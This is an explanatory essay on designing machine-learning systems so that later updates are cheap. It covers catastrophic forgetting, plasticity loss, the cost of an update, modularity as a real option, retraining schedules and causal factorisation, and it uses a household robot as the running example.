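# Designing learning systems so that later updates are cheap

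## Why learned systems are expensive to change

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Examples include spam filters, the large language models behind chatbots and the controllers of many robots. Engineers usually judge such a system by how well it performs when they finish training it, but most systems then stay in use for years. During that time facts change, tasks come and go, people withdraw the right to use their data, and owners want different things from the system. Each of these calls for an update, meaning a lasting change to the system's weights, stored data, memory, code or instructions after its first training. Two systems that perform equally well today can differ greatly in how expensive they will be to update, and much of that difference depends on choices their designers make before the first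 update.

A household robot that uses one neural network for fetching, tidying and answering questions may need several kinds of update. If the household moves, the robot must learn a new floor plan, which changes much of what it has learned about space but should not affect how it handles cups. If the council changes the glass collection from Tuesday to Thursday, only one fact needs correcting. If the robot passes to a new owner who wants no vacuuming before nine and the study door kept shut, those preferences change what counts as a job well done, while the world stays the same.

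### How training spreads knowledge over the weights

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another. The weights start out random, and learning consists of adjusting them, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news publication Transformer, explains. The training program runs an example through the network and measures the loss, which is how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure over a very large number of examples. In symbols, it replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η sets the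 size of the step.

Each training example, whether it is about floor plans or cups, changes most of the weights a little, so each weight ends up as a compromise between all the examples that changed it. Sharing weights is useful because what the network learns about doorways in one room helps it in the next. But sharing also makes corrections risky. The gradient for the new collection day depends only on the examples used in that update, so the update can damage other behaviours that rely on the same weights.

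In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested several open language models on multiple-choice questions, then trained each model only on the questions it had missed. Qwen2.5 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, learned 127 of the questions it had missed on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, but lost 193 that it had previously answered correctly. The same model did better on a set of science questions, gaining 62 and losing 19. In roughly half to three quarters of the weights, the changes that would help with the missed questions conflicted with those that would help with the questions already answered correctly.

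Knowledge may be spread widely across a model's weights, but the harm from an update can still be concentrated in particular places. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers froze one part of a language model after another while training the rest on new text. Forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the rows of weights used to score each word or word fragment as the next one. Within those embeddings, it occurred mainly in the rows for words that the new text seldom used.

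### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

In continual learning, a system keeps learning from a changing stream of data or tasks for as long as it is in use. Two different problems make this hard.

One well-known reason learned systems are expensive to change is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) attributes it to gradient steps that overwrite what the network learned from earlier tasks, and adds that it gets worse with more tasks and with greater differences between them. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to *Transformer* it is just as inevitable in large language models. Developers therefore freeze a model's weights when they release it. To change the weights later, they mix old training data with the new or retrain on all of it.

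The other fault is loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new things with a reasonable amount of training. A network can keep its old abilities and still become slow to learn new ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting word embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, five billion tokens at a time. After each full rotation, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its errors fell. The larger models got better at learning Vietnamese at first, but eventually every model got worse. The decline began after one rotation for the two smallest models and after seven for a model of 83 million parameters.

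The decline was relatively small, and it began later in larger models. But in the fitted curve, the onset grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. The decline also appeared in three of the smaller models when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so abrupt task switches are not the only cause. The twentieth update may therefore cost more than the first, even if it requires no more learning.

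However, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found across four benchmarks that networks keep their plasticity longer when one task changes gradually into the next. It gives a robot transferred to a new environment as an example of truly abrupt change. The household robot's move is that kind of change, but the change in collection day hardly is.

### What one update consumes

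Update cost has five components: computation, data, labour, checking and repair.

Computation is the expense people think of first. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, updating a large language model itself, rather than attaching a search tool or a database, can cost up to millions of dollars. This cost depends little on the size of the change. If every update to the robot goes through full retraining, correcting "Tuesday" to "Thursday" takes about as much computation as learning a new home.

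An update needs new data, and usually old data as well. A single sentence stating a fact is seldom enough to teach it to a model. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a second language model writes news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about each new event before training begins. The old data, which protects against forgetting, may no longer exist. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that help Bosch decide when machines need maintenance, across 25 product configurations that entered production over five years. The machines generate so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible. Continual-learning methods lowered the cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to baselines such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.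 Those indicators measure the cost of maintaining machines, so the result shows how much poor updating can add to a factory's maintenance costs, but not how much the updates themselves consumed.

Updates also take human labour, which is easy to see in practice but harder to find in the literature. Somebody has to notice the wrong answer, establish the right one, prepare the examples and approve the result. For the new owner's preferences, labour may well be the largest requirement, because only the owner can supply them, and the owner will not answer five hundred questions.

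Somebody then has to check the whole updated system, not just the part that was meant to change. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion piece in the Indian business newspaper Mint, points out that developers evaluate safety before release because the weights will not change afterwards. Once they do change, the old evaluation describes a different model. An average score is a poor substitute for a full check because it can hide new errors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip", and warns that such cases can disrupt software that relies on the model's output even when average accuracy has risen. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the negative flip rate, which is the share of previously correct answers that are wrong after the update, was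 17.5% for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU. If developers could easily predict which answers will flip, they could test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a predictor among signals available while the model runs and found none that works universally.

Repair comes last and deals with side effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour. For instance, models updated with Synapse sometimes became less reliable at reproducing exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane. Repairing side effects can be much less effective than preventing them. In *A Deafening Silence*, damping the training steps on the output layer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably. Editing the damaged rows after training recovered less than 5%.

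### Ashby's argument about joined systems

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby met the same difficulty in his homeostat, a machine made of four interacting electrical units. The units changed their own settings at random whenever a variable strayed too far, and stopped changing once the whole machine was stable. Ashby (1952) noted in *Design for a Brain* that if the machine adapted to one environment and then to another, it had to start again from nothing when it returned to the first, whereas a child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two.

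Waiting for a random setting that suits every environment at once is impractical when there are many environments. In Ashby's calculation, a machine tries ten random settings a second, and each has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment. The machine would take about a minute and a half to find a setting that suits three environments, and about three billion centuries to find one that suits twenty.

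Ashby traced the defect to the homeostat's wiring, in which every variable acted on every other. He called this arrangement fully connected, and a later edition of *Design for a Brain* calls it fully joined. A system of N parts illustrates the general argument. Each part is either right or wrong, and a part that is still searching has an even chance of coming right on each trial. If all the parts must come right on the same trial, the chance of success per trial is (1/2)^N and the average wait is 2^N trials. If the parts search one after another and each keeps its setting once it is right, each takes two trials on average and the whole takes 2N. If they all search at the same time and each keeps its setting once it is right, about half of the remaining parts settle on each trial, and the wait is roughly log₂ N plus one.

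| How the parts settle | Average wait, in trials | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must come right on the same trial | 2^N | 1,024 | about 10^301 |
| One after another, each kept once right | 2N | 20 | 2,000 |
| All searching at once, each kept once right | roughly log₂ N + 1 | about 5 | about 11 |

Ashby generalized the waits to N parts that each have a chance p of succeeding: 1/p^N if the parts must succeed together, N/p if they succeed in turn, and "of the order of" 1/p if they search independently. The exact average for independent search also grows slowly with N. He compared the process to the formation of a crystal, which would be impossible if billions of molecules had to fall into place simultaneously, but happens readily because each molecule that lands correctly stays.

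Adaptations accumulate only if something protects the earlier ones. According to Ashby, a first adaptation survives a second if and only if a wall of variables that stay constant separates the variables active in the first from the settings the second changes. The wall only has to hold while the first adaptation is in use.

Modern training uses the gradient to decide which direction to change each weight, rather than searching at random, so the figure of 2^N trials does not predict how long a neural network takes to train. The condition for keeping an adaptation still applies to neural networks, however, and ordinary training does nothing to meet it.

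The argument rests on two assumptions, and both can fail. One is that the system can judge each part separately. Ashby (1956), in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, concluded that a system which accumulates adaptations must direct its corrections fairly accurately to the parts at fault, and that each minor good needs its own adapting system. If a robot learns only that its owner was unhappy with how the morning went, it cannot tell whether the fault was in its map, its timetable or its manners.

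The other assumption is that a part, once right, stays right while others change. The same notebook describes what happens when this assumption fails. The more parts are already right, the more likely the next correction is to upset one of them, so the fraction of correct parts drifts towards a fixed value and stays there. For example, if each correction puts one part right and has a 2% chance of upsetting each part that is already right, gains and losses balance at 50 correct parts, whether the system has a hundred parts or a million.

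Real tasks also don't separate cleanly into parts. Ashby gave the example of a learner driver, who can practise steering on an empty road and gear changes at the bench but needs both at a sharp corner. In the robot's case, the owner's preference for keeping the study door shut also closes a route on the floor plan.

Designers have three main ways to get closer to the condition. An abstraction is a description that leaves out detail so that many cases can share it. If the robot's routines refer to "the bedroom" rather than a set of coordinates, they still work after the move once the robot has learned which room that is. A localised representation holds a piece of knowledge in a small, identifiable part of the system, such as the collection day in one entry of a table. A cached quantity is a computed result that the system stores so that later computation can start from it. If the robot has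 stored the routes between rooms and a corridor is blocked, it needs to recompute only the routes that pass through that corridor.

All three require work or storage before any update arrives. Somebody has to choose the abstraction, build the table or provide the storage, and the finished system may perform a little worse than one that shares everything. Ashby noted that a system that keeps r reactions apart merely by scattering them needs about r² places, or ten thousand for a hundred reactions, which he thought too wasteful. Placing them carefully takes less room but more design work. Whether the upfront work and storage are worthwhile depends on how many updates follow and of what kind.

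## Estimating whether a design that is easier to change will pay

The designer's first task is to list the updates to expect, how often each kind will come, and how good the grounds for the forecast are. For the household robot, the list might look like this:

| Kind of update | Expected rate | Grounds for the forecast | Does it fit the planned structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts, such as the collection day | 2 a month | Records from earlier robots | Yes, as an entry in a table |
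| An owner's preferences | 1 a month | Records from earlier robots, though owners vary | Yes, in a separate list |
| New objects and chores | 1 a month | A guess | No, it changes the main network |
| A move to another home | Once in several years | Housing statistics | Yes, in a separate map |

The last column depends on the design, because a different structure would suit different updates. This design keeps facts, preferences and the map separate from the main network, so three out of four updates in an ordinary month fit it.

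### The break-even condition

The alternative is a plain design, one network that the engineers retrain whenever something changes. Suppose the system will stay in use for H periods, with n updates in each. If a share q of the updates fit the planned structure, and each of those costs s less than it would under the plain design, the total saving is Hnqs. Against this stand the performance penalty, d per period, and the up-front cost, B. The structured design is cheaper overall if Hnqs > Hd + B, which rearranges to

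H(nqs − d) > B.

The structured design breaks even after B/(nqs − d) periods if nqs is greater than d, and never breaks even otherwise.

All the costs have to be in one unit, and a convenient one is the GPU-hour, an hour's use of one of the processors that train neural networks. Labour can be converted to GPU-hours by comparing their prices. If an engineer's hour costs as much as 30 GPU-hours, a design that saves twenty minutes of checking per update saves the equivalent of 10 GPU-hours, even if the computation stays the same. The performance penalty is harder to convert, because somebody has to decide how much money a small loss in the robot's performance is worth. Measuring s and d requires running both designs through the same updates.

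Suppose the structure takes 120 GPU-hours to build and there are four updates a month. Three of the four fit the structure, and each of those saves 10 GPU-hours, for a total of 30 a month. If the performance penalty is equivalent to 10 GPU-hours a month, the net saving is 20 a month, which recovers the initial 120 in 6 months.

An update that doesn't fit may take more work than under the plain design, because engineers have to work across boundaries they drew for another purpose. If each such update takes u extra work, the condition becomes H(nqs − n(1 − q)u − d) > B. With u = 6, the one misfit a month cuts the monthly gain from 20 to 14, and break-even moves to about 8.6 months.

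A modest error in the forecast can change which design the maker chooses. Suppose the maker plans to replace the whole system after a year and decides to build the structured design because of the figures above, including the cost of misfits.

| What happens | Monthly gain, in GPU-hours | Result, after repaying the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as forecast | 14 | 48 gained |
| Three updates a month arrive instead of four | 8 | 24 lost |
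| Half the updates fit instead of three quarters | −2 | 144 lost |
| The maker replaces the system after six months | 14 | 36 lost |

Over a year, the structured design is worthwhile only if more than about 69% of updates fit it. If a designer has seen twelve updates and nine would have fitted, the estimated share is 75%, but the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the true share could easily be below 69%. The designer may gain more from a few more months of records than from refining the design.

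### Modularity as a set of options

So far, uncertainty about the savings has not changed their expected value. If each fitting update is equally likely to save 5 or 15, the expected total is the same as if each saved exactly 10. This is true when the engineers make every update regardless of how it turns out, but not when they can try a new part first and install it only if it is better.

*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) treats a module as an option to replace one part of a system. In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price. The paper distinguishes hidden modules, whose inner design affects no other module, from visible modules, which contain the rules the others must follow to work together. Designers can replace an early version of a hidden module with a better one without changing the rest of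 the system.

Separate modules let engineers accept one replacement without accepting another. Suppose they have trained replacements for two parts of the robot, grasping and route planning, and each is equally likely to improve the robot by 10 or make it worse by 10. If the engineers can only replace the system as a whole, they must take both or neither. Both turn out well one time in four, for a gain of 20. Otherwise the pair brings no gain or does harm, and the engineers can reject it, so the expected gain is 5. With separate modules, they keep whichever replacements turn out well, and the expected gain is 5 for each module, or 10 in all.

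If the possible gain or loss rises to 20, the average candidate is still worth zero, but the expected gain doubles in both designs, to 10 for the whole system and 20 for the modules. The advantage of modules therefore grows from 5 to 10. Greater uncertainty raises the value of the option because the engineers can discard the bad outcomes and keep the good ones.

However, the candidates must be able to succeed or fail separately. If grasping and route planning always improve or fail together, the package is worth 20 half the time, its expected gain is 10, and splitting the system adds nothing. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, reach the same result in a fuller model: when modules are perfectly correlated and equally risky, splitting is worthwhile only if the modules themselves cost less or are worth more. This matters for learned modules because two networks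 trained on the same flawed data may well fail together.

Baldwin and Clark assume in their model that the values of modules are independent and normally distributed, with variance proportional to the number of design tasks in each. If the value of a redesign of the whole system has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the option to accept or reject that redesign is worth σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. If the designers split the system into J equal modules, each module's standard deviation is σ/√J. The J options together are then worth about 0.4σ√J, so four modules double the option value and nine triple it.

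The costs of splitting grow as well. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) subtracts the cost of making each module and the cost of setting the design rules, which usually rises with the number of modules. If σ is 100 GPU-hours and each module beyond the first adds 10 to these costs, the undivided system's option is worth 40. Four modules are worth 80 less 30, or 50, which is the maximum. Nine modules are worth 120 less 80, or 40, the same as the undivided system.

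Some modules deserve more investment than others. According to Clark and Baldwin, a module's option value depends on its technical potential (σ above, the spread of possible outcomes), the cost of each experiment, and how visible the module is to the others. When experiments cost less, designers can make several attempts and keep the best. Under the same assumptions, a second attempt at one module raises its option value from 0.40 to 0.68 of its standard deviation, and each later attempt adds less. Visibility lowers option value because replacing a visible module forces changes elsewhere. If every part of the robot relies on the same image-recognition network, improving that network may require retraining every part.

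*The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* lists conditions for this kind of valuation, including that people can rank the outcomes once they know them. This condition is hard to meet for learning systems, because a better average score can hide negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If engineers can't tell which module is better, the option to choose between them isn't worth paying for.

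Practitioners have had trouble estimating these values. In *Design rules* (2023), Baldwin reviews the shortcomings that kept people from adopting the tools in her book with Clark. In a thought experiment based on IBM's System/360 computers, the two had found that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable undivided one. But practitioners who tried the method kept asking where to get σ, and she had no answer. Analysts can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but most designs have no such record. A team that logs its updates and their test results is better placed to estimate σ, though its log covers the old design.

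The evidence that tight coupling makes change harder is better. In *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007) followed one successful commercial software product through six major releases over 15 years. They counted which source files called functions in which others, and compared what happened to tightly and loosely coupled files. The tightly coupled files were more likely to survive into later versions, which the researchers take as a sign that they were hard to remove. Their dependencies also changed more often for reasons unconnected with new functions. The study supports the claim that updates take less work in a modular system (a positive s). But it covers only one product, written by programmers, and the coupling wasn't assigned at random, so it doesn't show how large s will be for a neural network or whether s will exceed the performance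 penalty.

Uncertainty also raises the value of waiting. Rodrigues and Armada let the designer postpone the decision to split, which can help in the robot example. Suppose the share of updates that fit is equally likely to be 75% or 50%, and two months of records would show which. Building the structure at once saves a net 48 GPU-hours if the share is 75% and loses 144 if it is 50%, for an expected loss of 48. A designer who waits two months and builds only if the share is 75% has ten months left to save 14 GPU-hours a month, which leaves 20 after subtracting the 120 used to build the structure. The expected saving is therefore 10 GPU-hours. This advantage is small, and it disappears if adding the structure later takes 20 GPU-hours more than building it at the start.

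### What evolution paid for flexibility

In *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about living things, building on Andreas Wagner's theory of evolutionary innovation. Most single-celled organisms make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. Making the surplus takes a lot of resources, but it gives blind search many ways to reach a new chemical ability. Hanson illustrates this with a toy problem in which random changes rewire a circuit of logic gates. The search finds improvements easily with sixteen gates but not with four, which Hanson gives as the minimum for the task.

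Unlike metabolism, skeletons have no spare parts ready for new roles. Hanson attributes this to an environment predictable enough for evolution to commit to one good design. The downside is that skeletons adapt slowly and could fail badly in a sufficiently new environment. He suggests that human brains are more like metabolism, with a large stock of mental tools that can combine in many ways. Much of that stock would be idle in any one job, and he guesses that many jobs could do without 50% to 90% of it.

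In the terms of the break-even condition, evolution produced designs with a high d where n was large and hard to foresee, but not elsewhere. The argument is suggestive but not a test, because Hanson doesn't measure how predictable the two environments were, and because the burden of spare capacity differs too, since an animal has to carry a spare bone everywhere. Designers can still infer that one system may need both treatments. The robot's store of facts may be worth making flexible even at a high d, while its motor control, like a skeleton, is not.

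### When to retrain

Designers who choose the plain design still have to decide when to update it. Retraining too often wastes computation, while waiting too long leaves the model stale, so it makes more errors as the world becomes less like its training data. A common approach is to retrain whenever a drift detector signals a change. A drift detector is a statistical test of whether new data or the model's error rate still look like the past, and it doesn't factor in how much computation retraining takes.

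Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, weigh the cost of retraining a model against the cost of leaving it stale. In their example, an estate agency's customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, a drift detector may trigger retraining, but the agency would gain almost nothing from it. They therefore define the cost of staleness by the questions that users ask. For each question, they add up the model's errors on recent data, giving more weight to cases that resemble the question. They then subtract the same sum for the training data, so that a shift towards harder questions doesn't trigger retraining that wouldn't help.

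The owner states the cost of retraining in the same unit, for example by treating five seconds of training as equal to 150 wrong answers. The researchers' method, CARA, has three versions. One retrains when staleness passes a threshold, another when accumulated staleness does, and the third at regular intervals. Each version learns its threshold or interval from past data. The researchers compared them with the best schedule possible in hindsight. The table gives the average extra cost over that schedule on three real datasets, across a range of retraining costs.

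| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, staleness threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, regular intervals | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| Drift detector (ADWIN) | 286% | 86% | 74% |

On the electricity data, the drift detector retrained 20 times, while the best schedule averaged between two and three retrainings. Never retraining cost far less than following the detector. On the flight data, a fixed interval came within about 5% of the best schedule. These figures favor CARA somewhat because they measure staleness by CARA's own definition. The drift detector was often more accurate. It answered 80% of the forest questions correctly, compared with 66% to 70% for the versions of CARA.

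*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler objective, the sum of the model's error rate in each period and a charge α for every retraining. The charge is c/(eN), where c is the cost of retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. If a retraining costs as much as 2,000 errors and the model makes 10,000 predictions a week, α is 0.2. A retraining that lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points recovers its cost in four weeks.

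They also derive a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let L be the largest change in error rate, on any given data, that can result from training on the next period's dataset instead of the current one. Over T periods, the best schedule contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. If that number is below one, the owner should not retrain at all. The limit can allow more retrainings than are worthwhile. With α = 0.9, L = 0.01 and T = 12, it allows two. But a model retrained in period 6 uses data at most six periods newer than the original model's, so it can save at most 0.06 in each of the seven periods from 6 to 12, or 0.42 in total. That is less than half of α, the charge for one retraining, and retraining in any other period would save no more.

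L is difficult to know in practice, so their method forecasts accuracy directly. It fits a simple regression to the results of a few past models, each tested on later data. The regression predicts how accurate any model, including one that doesn't exist yet, will be on data from any future period, and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then estimates the range of total costs if the owner retrains now and if the owner keeps the current model. It picks the choice with the lower 95th-percentile cost, the level that choice would exceed only one time in twenty.

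Across a range of values of α, this method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, with CARA slightly ahead on flight delays. On three of the six, the margin over CARA was well under 1%. It was largest on wildlife photographs, where the method cost 3.05 against 3.74 for the next best and 2.50 for perfect hindsight. The electricity data show how the schedule responds to price:

| | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
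|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Regol and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA, staleness threshold | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |

When retraining was cheap, the new method still retrained less than half as often as the best schedule in hindsight, and its total cost was 16% higher.

These figures also show a weakness in the break-even condition, which treats the number of updates as fixed. With α at 0.9, the best schedule contains no retraining, so a designer who counted past updates would set n to zero and conclude that cheaper updates save nothing. Yet cutting α to 0.1 lowers the total cost under perfect hindsight from 2.68 to 1.93, because updates that were not worth making become worthwhile. Records from a system that is expensive to change therefore understate the savings from a cheaper one. A designer can correct for this by asking which updates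 the owners wanted but did not get.

### When the plain design is cheapest

A correction in the opposite direction can be larger. The break-even example compared the two designs one update at a time, but a full retraining can incorporate every change accumulated since the last one, with roughly the same computation as for a single change.

Suppose a full retraining of the robot takes 16 GPU-hours, so retraining for each of the four monthly updates takes 64 GPU-hours a month. The structured design takes 6 for each of the three updates that fit its structure and 22 for the one that doesn't, which comes to 50 a month with the performance penalty of 10. The difference is the monthly gain of 14 from before. Now suppose that, without the structured design, the engineers let changes accumulate and retrain every τ months, and that each waiting change causes errors equivalent to 2 GPU-hours a month.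 Retraining then takes 16/τ GPU-hours a month. Changes wait τ/2 months on average, so the errors add 4 × 2 × τ/2, or 4τ, a month. The total is lowest at τ = 2, where it is 16 GPU-hours a month, less than a third of the structured design's 50. In general, if a full retraining takes c GPU-hours, n changes arrive each month, and each waiting change causes errors equivalent to w GPU-hours a month, the best interval is √(2c/(nw)) months.

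With these figures, the structured design becomes cheaper to run only when delaying a change costs the equivalent of about 20 GPU-hours a month, and that is before counting the design's up-front cost. A plain system that its owners retrain occasionally is therefore often the cheapest choice, particularly when changes are few, hard to predict or affect the whole network, or when the system will soon be replaced. Labour weakens this case, because somebody still has to prepare and check each change, however many go into one retraining.

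The owner also can't wait two months to act if someone withdraws the right to use their data, or if the robot has learned to carry knives blade first. A designer can give these few kinds of urgent update a separate part of the system and leave everything else to the next retraining.

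## Drawing module boundaries around what changes

After deciding which kinds of update deserve their own module, a designer decides where each module should begin and end. The usual rule, which programmers have followed for decades, is to put things that change together in the same module and things that change separately in different ones. This rule is harder to apply to a learned system, because training can spread a piece of knowledge across any boundary the designer draws.

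### Information hiding and near decomposability

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways to divide a small program that produces a keyword index into modules. The obvious division follows the order of the work, with separate modules for reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting the results and printing them. All of these modules depend on how the program stores lines in memory, so a new storage format requires changing all of them. In Parnas's alternative, one module handles storage and the others reach the text only through it, so the same change affects only that module.

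Parnas named this principle information hiding. The conclusion to the 1972 paper, reproduced in the blog post *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (2016), advises designers to start with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, rather than with a flowchart. Each module should then hide one of those decisions from the other modules. *Parnas Modular Structure* adds that the interface, which is the set of assumptions modules may make about each other, should contain only assumptions that are unlikely to change.

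The household robot could have separate modules for recognising what it sees, interpreting requests, planning and moving. Alternatively, it could keep a map, a list of preferences and a table of facts alongside the main network, as in the break-even example.

| Update | What changes if modules follow the processing steps | What changes if modules follow the expected updates |
|---|---|---|
| A move to another home | Recognising, planning, moving | Map |
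| A new owner's preferences | Interpreting, planning | Preferences |
| A new collection day | Planning | Facts |
| A new kind of cup | Recognising, planning, moving | Main network |

The last row shows why counting the affected modules isn't enough. In the right-hand column, the new cup affects only one module, but that module is the largest and takes the most resources to update.

Most pieces of knowledge sometimes change together and sometimes separately, so the designer needs a threshold for when to combine two of them in one module. Suppose that separating two pieces adds 6 GPU-hours of coordination to each update that changes both, while combining them adds 2 GPU-hours of checking to each update that changes only one. If a share p of the updates changes both, separating them adds an average of 6p GPU-hours per update and combining them adds 2(1 − p). Combining them takes less compute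 if p is above 25%.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. One example was a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly among the cubicles in a room, but slowly between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long period it depends on the other rooms only through their average temperatures.

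Weak links between modules have a similar effect on updates. If each update to the robot's map also changes 0.1% of the answers that depend on other modules, checking the whole system every time is hardly worthwhile. But after 48 such updates, nearly 5% of those answers may have changed. A sensible policy is to test the changed module after every update and the whole system every few months.

### Two ways to split the same knowledge

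Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, put the rule into mathematical form for the simplest case, in which one variable causes another. In their example, A is rain and B is an open umbrella. The joint distribution P(A, B) gives the probability of each combination, and a model can factorise it, or split it into parts, in two ways:

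P(A, B) = P(A) P(B | A)

P(A, B) = P(B) P(A | B)

The causal model has one module for the chance of rain and another for the chance that someone carries an umbrella in each kind of weather. The reversed model has one module for the chance that someone carries an umbrella and another for the chance of rain given whether they do. Both models can fit the same data equally well, so testing them on data from before a change can't show which will be easier to update.

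Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the probability of an umbrella is 90% in rain and 10% otherwise. The climate then changes, and it rains on half of all days.

| Stored number | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | Causal | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chance of an umbrella in rain | Causal | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of an umbrella in dry weather | Causal | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an umbrella | Reversed | 0.26 | 0.50 |
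| Chance of rain, given an umbrella | Reversed | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Chance of rain, given no umbrella | Reversed | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The causal model has to correct one number, while the reversed model has to correct all three. The gap widens when the variables can take more values. If A and B each have N possible values, P(A) has N − 1 free parameters, because the probabilities must add up to one, and P(B | A) has N(N − 1). For N = 10, that is 9 parameters for P(A) and 90 for P(B | A). If only P(A) changes, the causal model has to relearn 9 parameters, but the reversed model has to relearn all 99, because both P(B) and P(A | B) depend on P(A).

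Bengio and colleagues' Proposition 1 explains why a model that learns by gradient descent can benefit. As the model adapts to the new data, the expected gradient for a module's parameters is zero if the original training got the module right, the module takes the true causes as its inputs, and the mechanism it describes has not changed. Such a module already fits the new data as well as it can, so on average the updates don't change its parameters.

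Individual examples still change the causal model's 90% figure. Suppose the model stores this figure as log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Each rainy day with an umbrella raises the log-odds by 0.1 times the step size, and each rainy day without one lowers it by 0.9 times the step size. These changes cancel out because umbrellas appear on nine rainy days out of ten. The reversed model's first module puts the chance of an umbrella at 0.26 when it is now 0.50, so its changes don't cancel out and instead raise its log-odds by an average of 0.24 times the step size.

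Bengio and colleagues tested the prediction with N = 10. They drew 100 training distributions at random and changed P(A) in 100 ways for each, which gave 10,000 runs. The causal model typically adapted faster, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough new data, the two models performed equally well. The right boundary therefore matters most when new examples are scarce, as when an owner will correct the robot only a few times.

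The speed of adaptation can also serve as a training signal for choosing the structure. Let σ(γ) be the system's current degree of belief that A causes B, where γ is an adjustable number and the function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. After each change in the data, both models adapt to a short run of new examples. For each model, the program multiplies together the probabilities that the model gave to those examples as they arrived, and calls the products L(A→B) and L(B→A). The loss is

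−log[σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)].

The gradient of this loss with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ is log L(A→B) minus log L(B→A). If the belief starts at 0.5 and the causal model leads by Δ = 2, the gradient is 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38. Training therefore raises γ, which increases the belief in the causal direction.

In the experiments, the belief came close to 1 within 500 changes. When small neural networks replaced the probability tables, 50 to 100 changes were enough. A single household robot updated four times a month would take about a year to produce 50 changes and ten years to produce 500, so its maker would have to pool records from many robots.

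The method also needs variables that correspond to the real causes. If the system observes only equal mixtures of A and B, the models for the two causal directions adapt equally fast. Bengio and colleagues trained a system to undo such mixing, but only in a case where it had to find a single unknown angle.

### When the effect changes

*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2021) describes the parameter-counting argument as appealing but not rigorous, because guarantees on how quickly stochastic gradient descent learns typically do not depend on the number of parameters to update. In its analysis, the two models differ mainly in the squared distance from their old parameters to the best new ones. If the cause changes, this distance is at least N times as large for the reversed model, so Bengio and colleagues' conclusion still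 holds. If the effect changes, either model can start closer to its best new parameters.

Suppose a company starts handing out umbrellas, and the chance of seeing one no longer depends on the weather. The causal model must correct two numbers and the reversed model three, so the parameter count favours the causal model. But under Le Priol and colleagues' formula, the causal model is closer to its new optimum than the reversed model is to its own only if the new chance of an umbrella is between about 39% and 93%. Outside that range, the reversed model is closer.

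This happened in the simulations that used 20 values per variable and drew the starting distributions by Bengio and colleagues' method. The causal model adapted faster when the cause changed, and the reversed model adapted faster when the effect changed. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was still faster on an even mix of the two kinds of change. With a different method of drawing the distributions, the causal model had only a slight advantage when the cause changed, and neither model had a consistent advantage when the effect changed.

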